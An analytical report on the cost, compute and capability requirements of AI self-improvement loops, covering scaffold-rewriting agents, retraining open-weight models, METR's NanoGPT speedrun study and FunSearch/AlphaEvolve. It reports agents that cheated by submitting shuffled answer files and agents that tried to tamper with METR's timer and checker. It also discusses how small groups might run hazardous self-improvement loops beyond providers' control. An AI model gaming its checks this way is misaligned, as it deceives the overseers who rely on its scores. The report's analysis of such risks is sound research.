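Cline says the whole Kimi K3 campaign cost $680 and used roughly a billion tokens. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the cost as about $50, which was the price of the last full test alone ($49.80). The campaign was far cheaper than the work it replaced. In January, four Cline engineers had spent a couple of weeks raising another model's score on Terminal-Bench by 10 percentage points.

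The company started the run with a single prompt, and people did little afterwards except restart the agent when it stopped. The agent found four useful repairs. It made the scaffold retry when the model's provider refused a request because of heavy traffic, which recovered five failed tasks. It stopped the scaffold from shutting down agents that were waiting for slow background jobs, which recovered two more. It also fixed a crash that ended one task before the model had received any text. The last repair discouraged the agent from using a command that sometimes killed the agent's own process, which recovered another two tasks.

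These ten tasks match the overall gain, although chance also played some part, since the improved scaffold scored 77 in one full test and 79 in the next. In nearly every case, the model could already do the work but the scaffold had been cutting it off. Half the gain came from coping with a busy provider, which would not have been a problem for someone running a private copy of K3. The run is therefore good evidence that an agent can debug a scaffold cheaply, but weak evidence that it can extend a model's abilities.

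Kimi K3 is open-weight, but the agent directing the work was GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The company also tried Claude Fable 5 and gave up because Anthropic's safety filter kept switching it to a weaker model. A provider can obstruct a loop in this way only if the loop depends on its service. The DeepSeek reruns had no such dependence, because one open-weight model both wrote the changes and attempted the tasks.

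### Testing takes most of the money

Weng and colleagues write that testing is the main cost of both their system and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and their prices support this. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost them $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $370 with Sonnet 4.5. Their run produced 40 agents with Haiku and 20 with Sonnet. Testing every agent on 60 tasks would cost $12,200, nearly all of the run's $13,000 cost. This estimate is approximate because they tested weak agents on fewer tasks and the best agents on more.

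The cost of the original Darwin run can be estimated in a similar way. Running sixty tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 each. All 80 new agents were tested on ten tasks, and the half or so that could still edit code were tested on fifty more. Without the longer tests for the best agents, that comes to about $16,600, three-quarters of the run's total cost.

The DeepSeek runs can be compared more directly. ELITE produced about 80 modified agents with 80 million tokens, or roughly a million per change. The Darwin rerun made about 25 changes. At ELITE's rate, writing them would have taken 25 million of the rerun's 2.9 billion tokens, or less than 1%. At ELITE's higher price per token, writing them would have made up about 6% of the rerun's cost.

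Testing does not always take such a large share. It took 60% of the tokens in Cline's campaign. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds of the hyperagent experiments on paper review and robot rewards used 33 million tokens for self-modification and about 51 million for testing. Yang and colleagues found that their method, by leaving out the tests, saved between 13% and 53% compared with searches that tested each new agent on only ten tasks.

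Cutting out the tests did not make the agents much worse. ELITE ended within three points of the two systems that used the 60 tasks as feedback. It did better on other benchmarks, gaining 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot, while neither of the other two systems moved by more than 1.3 points on either. The extra spending had mostly improved performance on the practice tasks. But ELITE needed its automatic checks for broken code. Without them, its average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

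A group that wants to know what its agent can do still has to test the result. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, reports costs of $166 to about $800 for one agent to attempt 300 tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. Testing is much cheaper with older benchmarks and small models. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a cost of around $25 for one pass through 812 tasks from the original WebArena with GPT-5-mini. The price of a SWE-bench Verified attempt has fallen from nearly $6 in the Darwin experiment to about two cents for the starting agent in SelfSearch, an adapted version of the Darwin agent running on a newer model. A hobbyist can now afford a search that once required a research grant, even with the cost of testing included.

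### From dollars to FLOP

Converting these costs into FLOP allows a comparison with training runs. Take the $13,000 that Group-Evolving Agents cost on SWE-bench, and suppose that a million tokens cost $3:

$13,000 ÷ $3 per million tokens ≈ 4.3 billion tokens

Many models use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. If the model has 100 billion of them, then

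4.3 × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is roughly 1/100,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok-3's training run exceeded. One H100-class card running at 30% of its peak speed would take about 34 days to do the calculation, ignoring its limited memory, and Harvard's cluster would take about 43 minutes. Buying 10²⁶ FLOP of inference at the same price per FLOP would cost $1.5 billion.

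Each step rests on an assumption that could be wrong:

| Assumption | How it could be wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens cost $3 per million | Cline paid $0.68 on average, and the Darwin rerun less than 2 cents | 4 times higher at Cline's price, about 190 times higher at the rerun's |
| The model has 100 billion active parameters | Anthropic does not publish the number for its models | 10 times higher or lower if the number is |
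| Each active parameter takes 2 FLOP per token | This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text | Perhaps twice as high for very long texts |
| Every token needs new computation | Agents resend the same text at each step, and providers can reuse stored results | About 10 times lower if nine-tenths of the tokens are reused |
| All the money buys tokens | Some may pay for servers | A fifth lower if a fifth does |

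The compute estimate depends most on the assumed price per token. The website Live in the Future says Kimi K3 has a blended list price of $2.31 per million tokens and 60 to 80 billion active parameters, so the assumed figures are reasonable for a large model at list price. Users often pay much less per token, probably in large part because providers charge less for reused text. But reused text also takes little new computation, so correcting the price without correcting for reuse would make the estimate far too high.

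Even if the lowest price applied, the model were ten times larger, long texts doubled the work, and nothing were reused, the run would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a thirtieth of 10²⁶. That combination is very unlikely, because the cheapest tokens don't come from the largest models.

Token counts give a better check because they don't depend on price. If the models have 100 billion active parameters, the 2.9 billion tokens in the Darwin rerun come to about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the 1 billion in Cline's campaign to about 2 × 10²⁰. Both figures are close to the estimate from dollars. These loops therefore use far less compute than a frontier training run, although the exact ratio is uncertain.

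### The cost of the model itself

None of these figures includes the cost of training the model that did the work. Someone who believes that dangerous self-improvement needs frontier-scale compute could object that they therefore omit nearly all of the expense. Piper's figure of a billion dollars for pretraining is about 77,000 times the cost of the Group-Evolving run.

The reply is that whoever runs the loop does not pay to train the model, except for the small share of training costs included in a closed model's token price. This is convincing as long as a suitable model is already available.

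The published figures also leave out smaller costs. Yang and colleagues refined their prompts in pilot searches before the $4.03 run, and skilled researchers designed every system in the table. Zhang, Hu and colleagues have released their code, as have several other teams, so a newcomer can avoid much of this expense by downloading it.

### A small bill for a bounded gain

These costs matter most for bounded loops. A small company could afford to run even the most expensive of them, and an individual could afford several of them. If a loop like these could take an open-weight model past a hazardous level, the price would offer little protection, and a group whose first attempt failed could try again many times.

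The costs are much less informative about a loop that keeps improving indefinitely. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successful update came in the second of ten rounds and raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The remaining eight rounds added only 5 percentage points. If each round cost the same, the early gain cost about 7 cents a point and the later one $1.28, about 17 times as much. Part of the slowdown may have occurred because the test had few unsolved tasks left, but multiplying the cost of the first few points still does not give the cost of open-ended progress.

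An open-ended loop would also have costs that these runs did not, because it would need harder tests as it mastered the old ones, and eventually a better model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future system might rewrite its own training script and update the model itself, but they left that out of their experiment because training such models takes a lot of computation.

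## Loops that retrain an open-weight model on modest hardware

An agent that rewrites only its scaffold eventually reaches a limit set by its model's weights. Retraining changes the weights, so it might raise that limit. A small group that could keep raising it would no longer depend on others to release stronger models, and that dependence is the main obstacle to a self-sustaining loop on modest hardware.

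### From scored attempts to new weights

A retraining loop repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. An evaluator scores each attempt, for example by running a program and comparing its predictions with hidden answers.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts.

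Supervised fine-tuning handles the third step by discarding weak attempts and training the model to reproduce the rest. The examples can also come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Reinforcement learning learns from weak attempts too. It gives each attempt an *advantage*, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it. One rule, borrowed from work on retraining models while they search for mathematical discoveries, gives attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ the advantage

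e^(*βr*ᵢ) / (average of e^(*βr*) over the other attempts) − 1

If *β* is 3 and four attempts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, their advantages are −0.77, −0.56, −0.09 and +2.99. Training therefore pushes the model hard towards the best attempt and slightly away from the second best. This suits a search that uses only the best program it finds.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA, a method that needs less, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, a LoRA of rank 32 trains two thin tables with about 262,000 numbers in total, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million.

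### A small model trained to build models

*Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of training to machine-learning engineering, the work of building a model for a given dataset. The researchers started from the same open-weight model as the Mendel Gödel Machine, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. They assembled 5,758 practice tasks, nearly all from the data-science competition site Kaggle, and trained the model to draft, improve, and repair programs, and to combine pairs of them.

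The team first fine-tuned the model on 26,259 examples, about 98% of them written by GLM-4.7, a different open-weight model. They then used reinforcement learning, with 256 new programs in each batch. In early experiments, some smaller models learned to cheat by shuffling the sample answer file and submitting it. The team therefore had o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model, inspect each program before it ran, and penalised cheating.

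The test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions, scored by how often a system's entry would have won a medal. Using the same search program over three runs, the original model won 26 of a possible 66 medals (39.39%) and the retrained model won 40 (60.61%). The standard deviations between runs were 6 and 8 percentage points, so the gain is probably real. A second model with 30 billion parameters improved almost as much, from 34.85% to 53.03%.

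The retrained 35-billion-parameter model reached 71.21% with a stronger search program, which explores in parallel and starts with general advice distilled from public competition material. This last improvement came from the scaffold. Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters, scored 72.73% in a single run with a general-purpose coding agent, so a small model can nearly match a very large one on a task it has been trained on.

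The gain carried over less clearly to other work. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, the retrained model matched or beat the published result on seven, compared with five for the original model and all ten for Claude Opus 4.7.

### The hardware that trained it

Each MLE-Bench task ran for 12 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with its memory capped at 12 GB. But that card ran only the programs the model wrote. The model itself takes up about 70 GB at 16-bit precision, so it must have run elsewhere. Its download page, FrontisAI's *Frontis MA1 35B*, gives a command for running it across eight GPUs, although a compressed version is also available for local use.

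FrontisAI lists eight H200s, data-centre cards with more memory than H100s, for the fine-tuning stage. The amount of computation was small. Going by the median lengths of the examples, three passes through them come to roughly 800 million tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the total is

8 × 10⁸ tokens × 6 × 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Eight such cards could do this in under two hours at 30% of their peak speed. The real run probably took longer, because models that use only some of their weights for each token are harder to train efficiently.

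Neither the paper nor the download page specifies the hardware used for reinforcement learning, but *oss agentic rl reproduction*, a developer's record of attempts to rerun published training recipes, provides an indirect clue. It lists 64 H100 GPUs for an official example that trains the same Qwen model with the same software. Harvard's cluster has about 18 times as many GPUs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured an average of 51 minutes per training step, down from 97 before they stopped making the trainer wait for the slowest program in each batch. At that pace, 40 steps on 64 rented H100s would cost roughly $3,300 to $6,500. The actual cost could be several times higher, because the full run may have taken many more steps and the practice programs needed their own GPUs.

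Smaller models need less hardware. The same developer retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on four H100s and raised its success rate on held-out tasks from about 15.5% to 51%. An 8-billion-parameter model on eight H100s improved only from 25.4% to 30.8%. The 64-card recipe never ran because the developer had neither the required test environment nor the training data. That obstacle is shrinking, since Yang, Jiang and colleagues have published 1,415 complete tasks, scripts for preparing and scoring the rest, and their training code.

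| Retrained model | Training hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Frontis-MA1) | 8 H200s for fine-tuning; not given for reinforcement learning | 39.39 → 60.61% on MLE-Bench Lite |
| gpt-oss-120b (SIA) | H100s, number not given | Gains on three separate tasks |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 H100s | 15.5 → 51% on held-out tasks |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 H100s | 25.4 → 30.8% |

A university group or a small company could therefore do this kind of retraining, and people can rent the cards for the smallest runs by the hour. A hobbyist with one consumer card could run the resulting programs but not repeat the Frontis training.

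### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*SIA* combines retraining with scaffold changes. Its supervisor reads the full log of each run and then either rewrites the scaffold or retrains the model, choosing the reinforcement-learning method to suit the task. The model under training is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the weight changes use LoRA. On each of three tasks, the supervisor edited the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to the weights:

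| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | After retraining too | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 Chinese criminal charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up a GPU program used in protein prediction (microseconds) | 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

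Scaffold changes produced most of the improvement in the gene-data task and over half of it in the legal task, but barely helped with the GPU program. According to a commentary on *SIA*, SIA made the GPU program 14 times faster, compared with 1.5 times for Claude Code running on the closed model Opus 4.7. Training an open-weight model on a single task can evidently make it outperform a stronger closed model used off the shelf on that task.

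The legal result is the least reliable of the three. The model's attempts were scripts for sorting cases, and during training the researchers scored them on the same test cases that produced the final figure. Some of the 20-point gain from retraining may therefore be overfitting. The GPU result is easier to trust because a program that runs faster on the real card is useful however the training produced it. But according to the commentary, each result comes from a single run, with no measure of how much chance contributed.

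The comparison also leaves out two useful controls. One would retrain the weights without improving the scaffold first. The other would freeze the original model's weights, give it as many attempts as the training stage used, and keep the best. Without the second control, the comparison can't rule out that some of the apparent benefit of retraining comes from making more attempts.

SIA also depends on a closed model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first scaffold and acted as supervisor throughout, and the researchers did not test the system with an open-weight supervisor. Anthropic could in principle cut off such a loop; its safety filter obstructed Cline's attempt to use Claude Fable 5.

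### Whether the improved model ran the next round

Every reinforcement-learning run is weakly recursive, because each updated model generates the attempts used to train the next one. A self-sustaining loop would also require the improved model to direct the next round of training and gain at least as much from it as from the previous one.

Frontis-MA1 has been through only one generation. GLM-4.7 wrote its examples, people designed its training, and the model worked on tasks such as identifying leaves and bird calls. Yang, Jiang and colleagues write that their system does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement, partly because the agent takes little part in improving language models themselves. A direct test would have Frontis-MA1 write the examples for a second generation, train a fresh copy of the Qwen model on them, and compare the result with Frontis-MA1. This experiment would be more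 informative than another benchmark score because Frontis-MA1's skill is close to what such a loop would need.

SIA ran several rounds in which gpt-oss-120b attempted the tasks and improved through retraining. Claude, which never changed, was the supervisor and decided what to do next. The researchers propose training the supervisor on the results of its own decisions, which they write would create a "genuinely recursive structure".

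Work on self-generated training data comes closer. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method for training a model on notes it writes itself. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read a passage and wrote down facts that followed from it. The researchers trained a copy of the model on those notes and tested the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then trained the model to write more notes like the ones that had helped most, and the improved model wrote the notes for the next round.

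The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% after also training on its own notes, and 47.0% after two rounds of learning to write better notes. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. The improved model did run the next round here, but it mostly settled on a good style of note-taking, which could improve only so much. Repeated updates also made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

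None of these experiments shows a retraining loop whose gains hold up from one generation to the next. They are also weak evidence against such a loop, because Frontis-MA1 stopped after one generation and SEAL taught only one narrow skill.

### Drawing out ability or adding it

Sceptics have a further reply, that retraining mostly draws out ability the weights already contain. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in *k* attempts is

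1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If retraining raises the success rate to 30%, the model's score on a single attempt rises fifteenfold, but the set of problems it can eventually solve hardly changes. If the initial success rate is zero, the model never produces a correct attempt for reinforcement learning to reward.

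Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised success on the first attempt but added little when models could make many attempts, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could introduce solutions the original model had not produced. Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite this analysis as a reason for their two-stage design. If Yue and colleagues are right, a small group can expand the range of problems its model can solve mainly by distilling from a better model, so it still depends on other people's training runs.

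*SIA* offers evidence on the other side. In the gene-data task, the first retrained version rounded its estimates to whole, non-negative numbers, since a cell can't contain a fraction of a molecule. No scaffold round had produced that step, and the researchers conclude that retraining added knowledge that scaffold changes could not provide. But the scaffold loop ran for only a small number of rounds, and an idea that turns up in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten attempts. Training samples far more attempts, so it may have found and reinforced an idea the model rarely produced. The same doubt applies to the efficient GPU programs, although a twelvefold speed-up over the best scaffold result would be a lot to attribute to luck.

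The Frontis result is harder to attribute to a better first guess, because the search tries dozens of programs per task. The retrained model tested about 46 per task, and the original model won 14 fewer medals with the same 12 hours. It is unclear how much of that difference came from copying GLM-4.7. The retrained model did outperform GLM-4.7, which scored 51.5% with the same search program, but the gap of six medals out of 66 is not much larger than the variation between runs.

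So distillation can probably add ability, while reinforcement learning on a small budget mostly makes rare successes common. That limits a loop meant to improve indefinitely, because it would run out of successes its model can already reach by chance. It offers much less protection against a bounded loop, because greater reliability is useful in itself. Someone attacking a live computer network, for example, can't make 256 visible attempts and keep the best one. If an attack takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, even if retraining has given the model no new abilities.

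## How capable the starting model must be

danielms judges that today's open-weight models are not capable enough to start improving themselves. Whether that is right depends on what "enough" means. Let *g* be the gain from a loop's first round, and let *r* be the ratio of each round's gain to the gain before it. If *r* stays constant, the gains from *n* rounds add up to

*g* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

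If the first round gains *g* points and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed *g* / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. For a first gain of 10 points, that limit is 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. The two loops are hard to tell apart at first, since they have gained 15 and 19 points after two rounds. If *r* is exactly 1, each round adds another 10 points and the total grows without limit. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

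If *g* is zero or negative, the starting model is too weak to start a loop. If *g* is positive, a bounded loop can still stall before it reaches a hazardous level. A system that starts 30 points below that level never reaches it when *r* is 0.5, but passes it in the fourth round when *r* is 0.9. Only a self-sustaining loop needs *r* to be at least 1.

### Why benchmark points are a poor unit for *r*

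The same self-improvement run can appear to fade, hold steady or explode, depending on how its gains are measured. Suppose an agent fails 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and each round of self-improvement halves its failure rate, to 40%, then 20%, then 10%. In percentage points, its gains are 40, 20 and 10, so *r* is 0.5 and the loop appears to be fading. In halvings of the failure rate, every round gains the same amount, so *r* is 1. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 1.25 to 2.5, 5 and 10, so by that measure the gains double each round and *r* is 2.

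*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same rise in temperature. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. This limitation also affects the evidence that scaffold loops level off, because scores near a benchmark's maximum have little room to rise even if the system keeps improving.

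Time horizons avoid the ceiling but have a similar problem. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

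A better unit is something that feeds into the next round, such as training efficiency. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that 1% more efficiency leads to about 0.6% more research effort, which eventually yields about 0.6% more efficiency. So *r* is about 0.6 in this unit, and an initial 10% gain in efficiency would grow to about 25% over all later rounds.

That estimate is very uncertain. Naam claims the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as in the highest estimates, the 9% figure implies an *r* of about 1.3. All these values are for leading companies using their best models. Nobody appears to have estimated *r* for a small group with an open-weight model.

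### Models too weak to begin

People can make up for some of a weak system's failings. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. But Ren and colleagues point out that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) uses a language model to improve programs, including its own code, and its success depended on which model it used. When Zelikman and colleagues ran it with GPT-4, average performance rose from round to round. With GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open-weight model, performance fell. An archive of earlier versions would limit the damage from a bad rewrite, but it wouldn't help a model find improvements that are beyond its ability.

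STOP is now mainly of historical interest because small open-weight models have since passed this threshold. The Mendel Gödel Machine made large gains with a 35-billion-parameter model. However, improving a scaffold is fairly easy because the first scaffold often has obvious faults. Finding an improvement is much harder when skilled people have already spent months looking for one.

### Agents against a well-optimised training script

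The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this harder kind. Contestants use eight H100 cards to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, until its error on unseen text falls to a fixed target. The fastest script wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

METR used the contest in July 2026 to measure what it calls an agent's *expenditure horizon*: the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. Beyond that budget, people are the better buy. If an agent with *x* dollars makes the script *A*(*x*) per cent faster, and people need $2,500 for each 1%, the expenditure horizon is the value of *x* at which

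*A*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

An agent that finds a 1% improvement early and then gets stuck has a horizon of $2,500.

METR's estimate of the cost of human labor is rough. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which took about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% improvement. That is about 14 hours for each 1%, including time spent on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records from their code, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded up. The figure leaves out the cost of graphics cards, though both contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

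METR then ran six models as agents, one run each, with budgets of up to $10,000 over five days. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments and started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. The agents could edit the training code but not the timer or the program that checked the result. METR had added these protections after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR tested their scripts again. The time a script takes varies from run to run, and these agents had kept changes that merely got lucky. Their expenditure horizons were therefore zero. The other four models found real improvements, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. The two strongest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

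| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | If it costs $2,500 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizons change greatly with the assumed cost of human work, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The difference between them and GPT-5 is more reliable because GPT-5 found nothing that survived retesting, whatever cost is assumed.

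A model could also appear to make a gain by recalling improvements it already knew. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 applied improvements it knew from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results. It also asked the models about records set after the March one, and none showed any knowledge of them.

The improvements were modest in quality as well as size. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but considered most of them "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. One exception was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training text, which it found by studying how long each step took. The acceptable ideas gave Opus 4.8 a speed-up of roughly 0.9%, about 60% of its total, and GPT-5.5 a speed-up of roughly 0.5%, about half of its total.

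Experiments took 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, which in a $10,000 run leaves $1,000 to $3,000 for running the model. In a scaffold loop, by contrast, running the model accounts for most of the cost. METR thinks the agents used their 32 cards wastefully, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the largest speed-up much, which would mean that the models ran short of good ideas before the budget became the main limit.

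The study measures *g* and not *r*, because a faster NanoGPT script doesn't improve Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer could apply the full 1.5% to training its next model, and *r* were 0.6, the total gain would still be less than 4%. One such run is far from an intelligence explosion, although a company can do thousands of them on different parts of its training process.

*tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives METR's time horizon for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5.2, which did find real improvements, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on a later version of METR's tests. The ability to improve a well-optimised script may therefore appear somewhere between these two horizons, but this is only a guess because each model was run once.

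### What public models can do now

Public models have moved well past that range. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update for November, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original tasks had doubled about every four months, and the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

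The models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations matters particularly for self-improvement, because the process needs harder tests once a model has mastered the old ones. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

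Long horizons on benchmarks may also overstate what a model can do in a real research group. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with AI companies' own data on how they use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and nobody has written a test for most of them.

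AI agents' performance varies widely between tasks, even within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. A self-improvement loop that needs all of these skills is limited by the weakest one, unless a person steps in.

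A stronger model also helps when people stay involved. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. With human help, a small group may therefore be able to start a self-improvement loop with a model too weak to run it alone. The loop could still count as self-sustaining as long as the amount of human help doesn't have to grow.

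### Whether open-weight models are capable enough

The answer depends on what the loop asks of its model:

| What the model must do | Evidence from closed models | Evidence from open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a scaffold | Many successes since GPT-4 | Successes with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Improve a well-optimised training script | Small real gains with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | No published NanoGPT test |
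| Direct research | People still choose the direction at leading companies | No demonstration |

For scaffolds, danielms's judgement is out of date. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has already started such loops without help from a closed model, though their gains were bounded.

It is less clear whether open-weight models can improve training scripts. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. If open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, the best open-weight models in December should roughly match the closed models of August. METR tested Opus 4.8 before August, so the December models would probably find real improvements to NanoGPT as well.

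But that is an inference from general ability, and nobody appears to have published an expenditure horizon for Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 or any newer open-weight model. A model can do well on ordinary programming and still, like GPT-5, mistake noise for progress. The closest evidence comes from Frontis-MA1, the small open-weight model retrained for machine-learning engineering, but its tasks were mostly data-science competitions, where a competent standard method often wins a medal. Repeating METR's experiment would cost about $10,000 per model, so a university could afford to settle the question.

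Directing research means choosing which problems to work on, recognising when an approach has failed, and deciding which small results deserve a large experiment. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

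A self-improvement loop may speed up even if its model can't direct research. People still choose most of the research directions at Anthropic, where METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range for that speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

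Anthropic also has large computing clusters and many expert researchers, so its progress does not measure *r* for a loop on fixed resources. A small group with a few good researchers could supply its own research direction, but it would still have to find out which of its ideas work.

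## What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed to make useful discoveries

Ideas are easiest to test when a computer can score every one of them. Google DeepMind built two systems that rely on such scoring, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, and both found solutions that people had not. Other groups have since matched some of those results for a few hundred dollars, so we can now see where Google's resources mattered.

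FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly improve solutions to outside problems without changing their own scaffold or weights. They matter for self-improvement because the problem can be part of AI development, such as improving the code that trains the next model.

### How the search works

A person supplies a starting program, which may be very crude, and an evaluator that returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

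1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes a change to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system adds the new program to the database, where a high score makes it more likely to become a parent.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the second paper on AlphaEvolve, compares this process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations. Most mutations fail, but each failure wastes only the compute used to generate and test it, so a model that is usually wrong can still find something new.

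Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) found in *ShinkaEvolve* that a search does better if it doesn't always modify the best program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had found the same with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### FunSearch

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values and lines wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496. It evolved a short function that ranked the points. Fixed code then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.

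FunSearch, the earlier system, needed many attempts but not a powerful model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch used millions of samples from small models trained only on code, and gained nothing from larger ones. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who built FunSearch, estimated that repeating one of their experiments with StarCoder, an open-weight 15-billion-parameter model, would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines, which a small research budget could cover. FunSearch's main weakness was its narrow range. It could change only 10 to 20 lines of code, and Davis, who reviewed both systems, counts four mathematical problems on which it succeeded.

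### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can edit whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. It used two closed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to provide occasional better ones. It needed thousands of samples, while FunSearch had needed millions.

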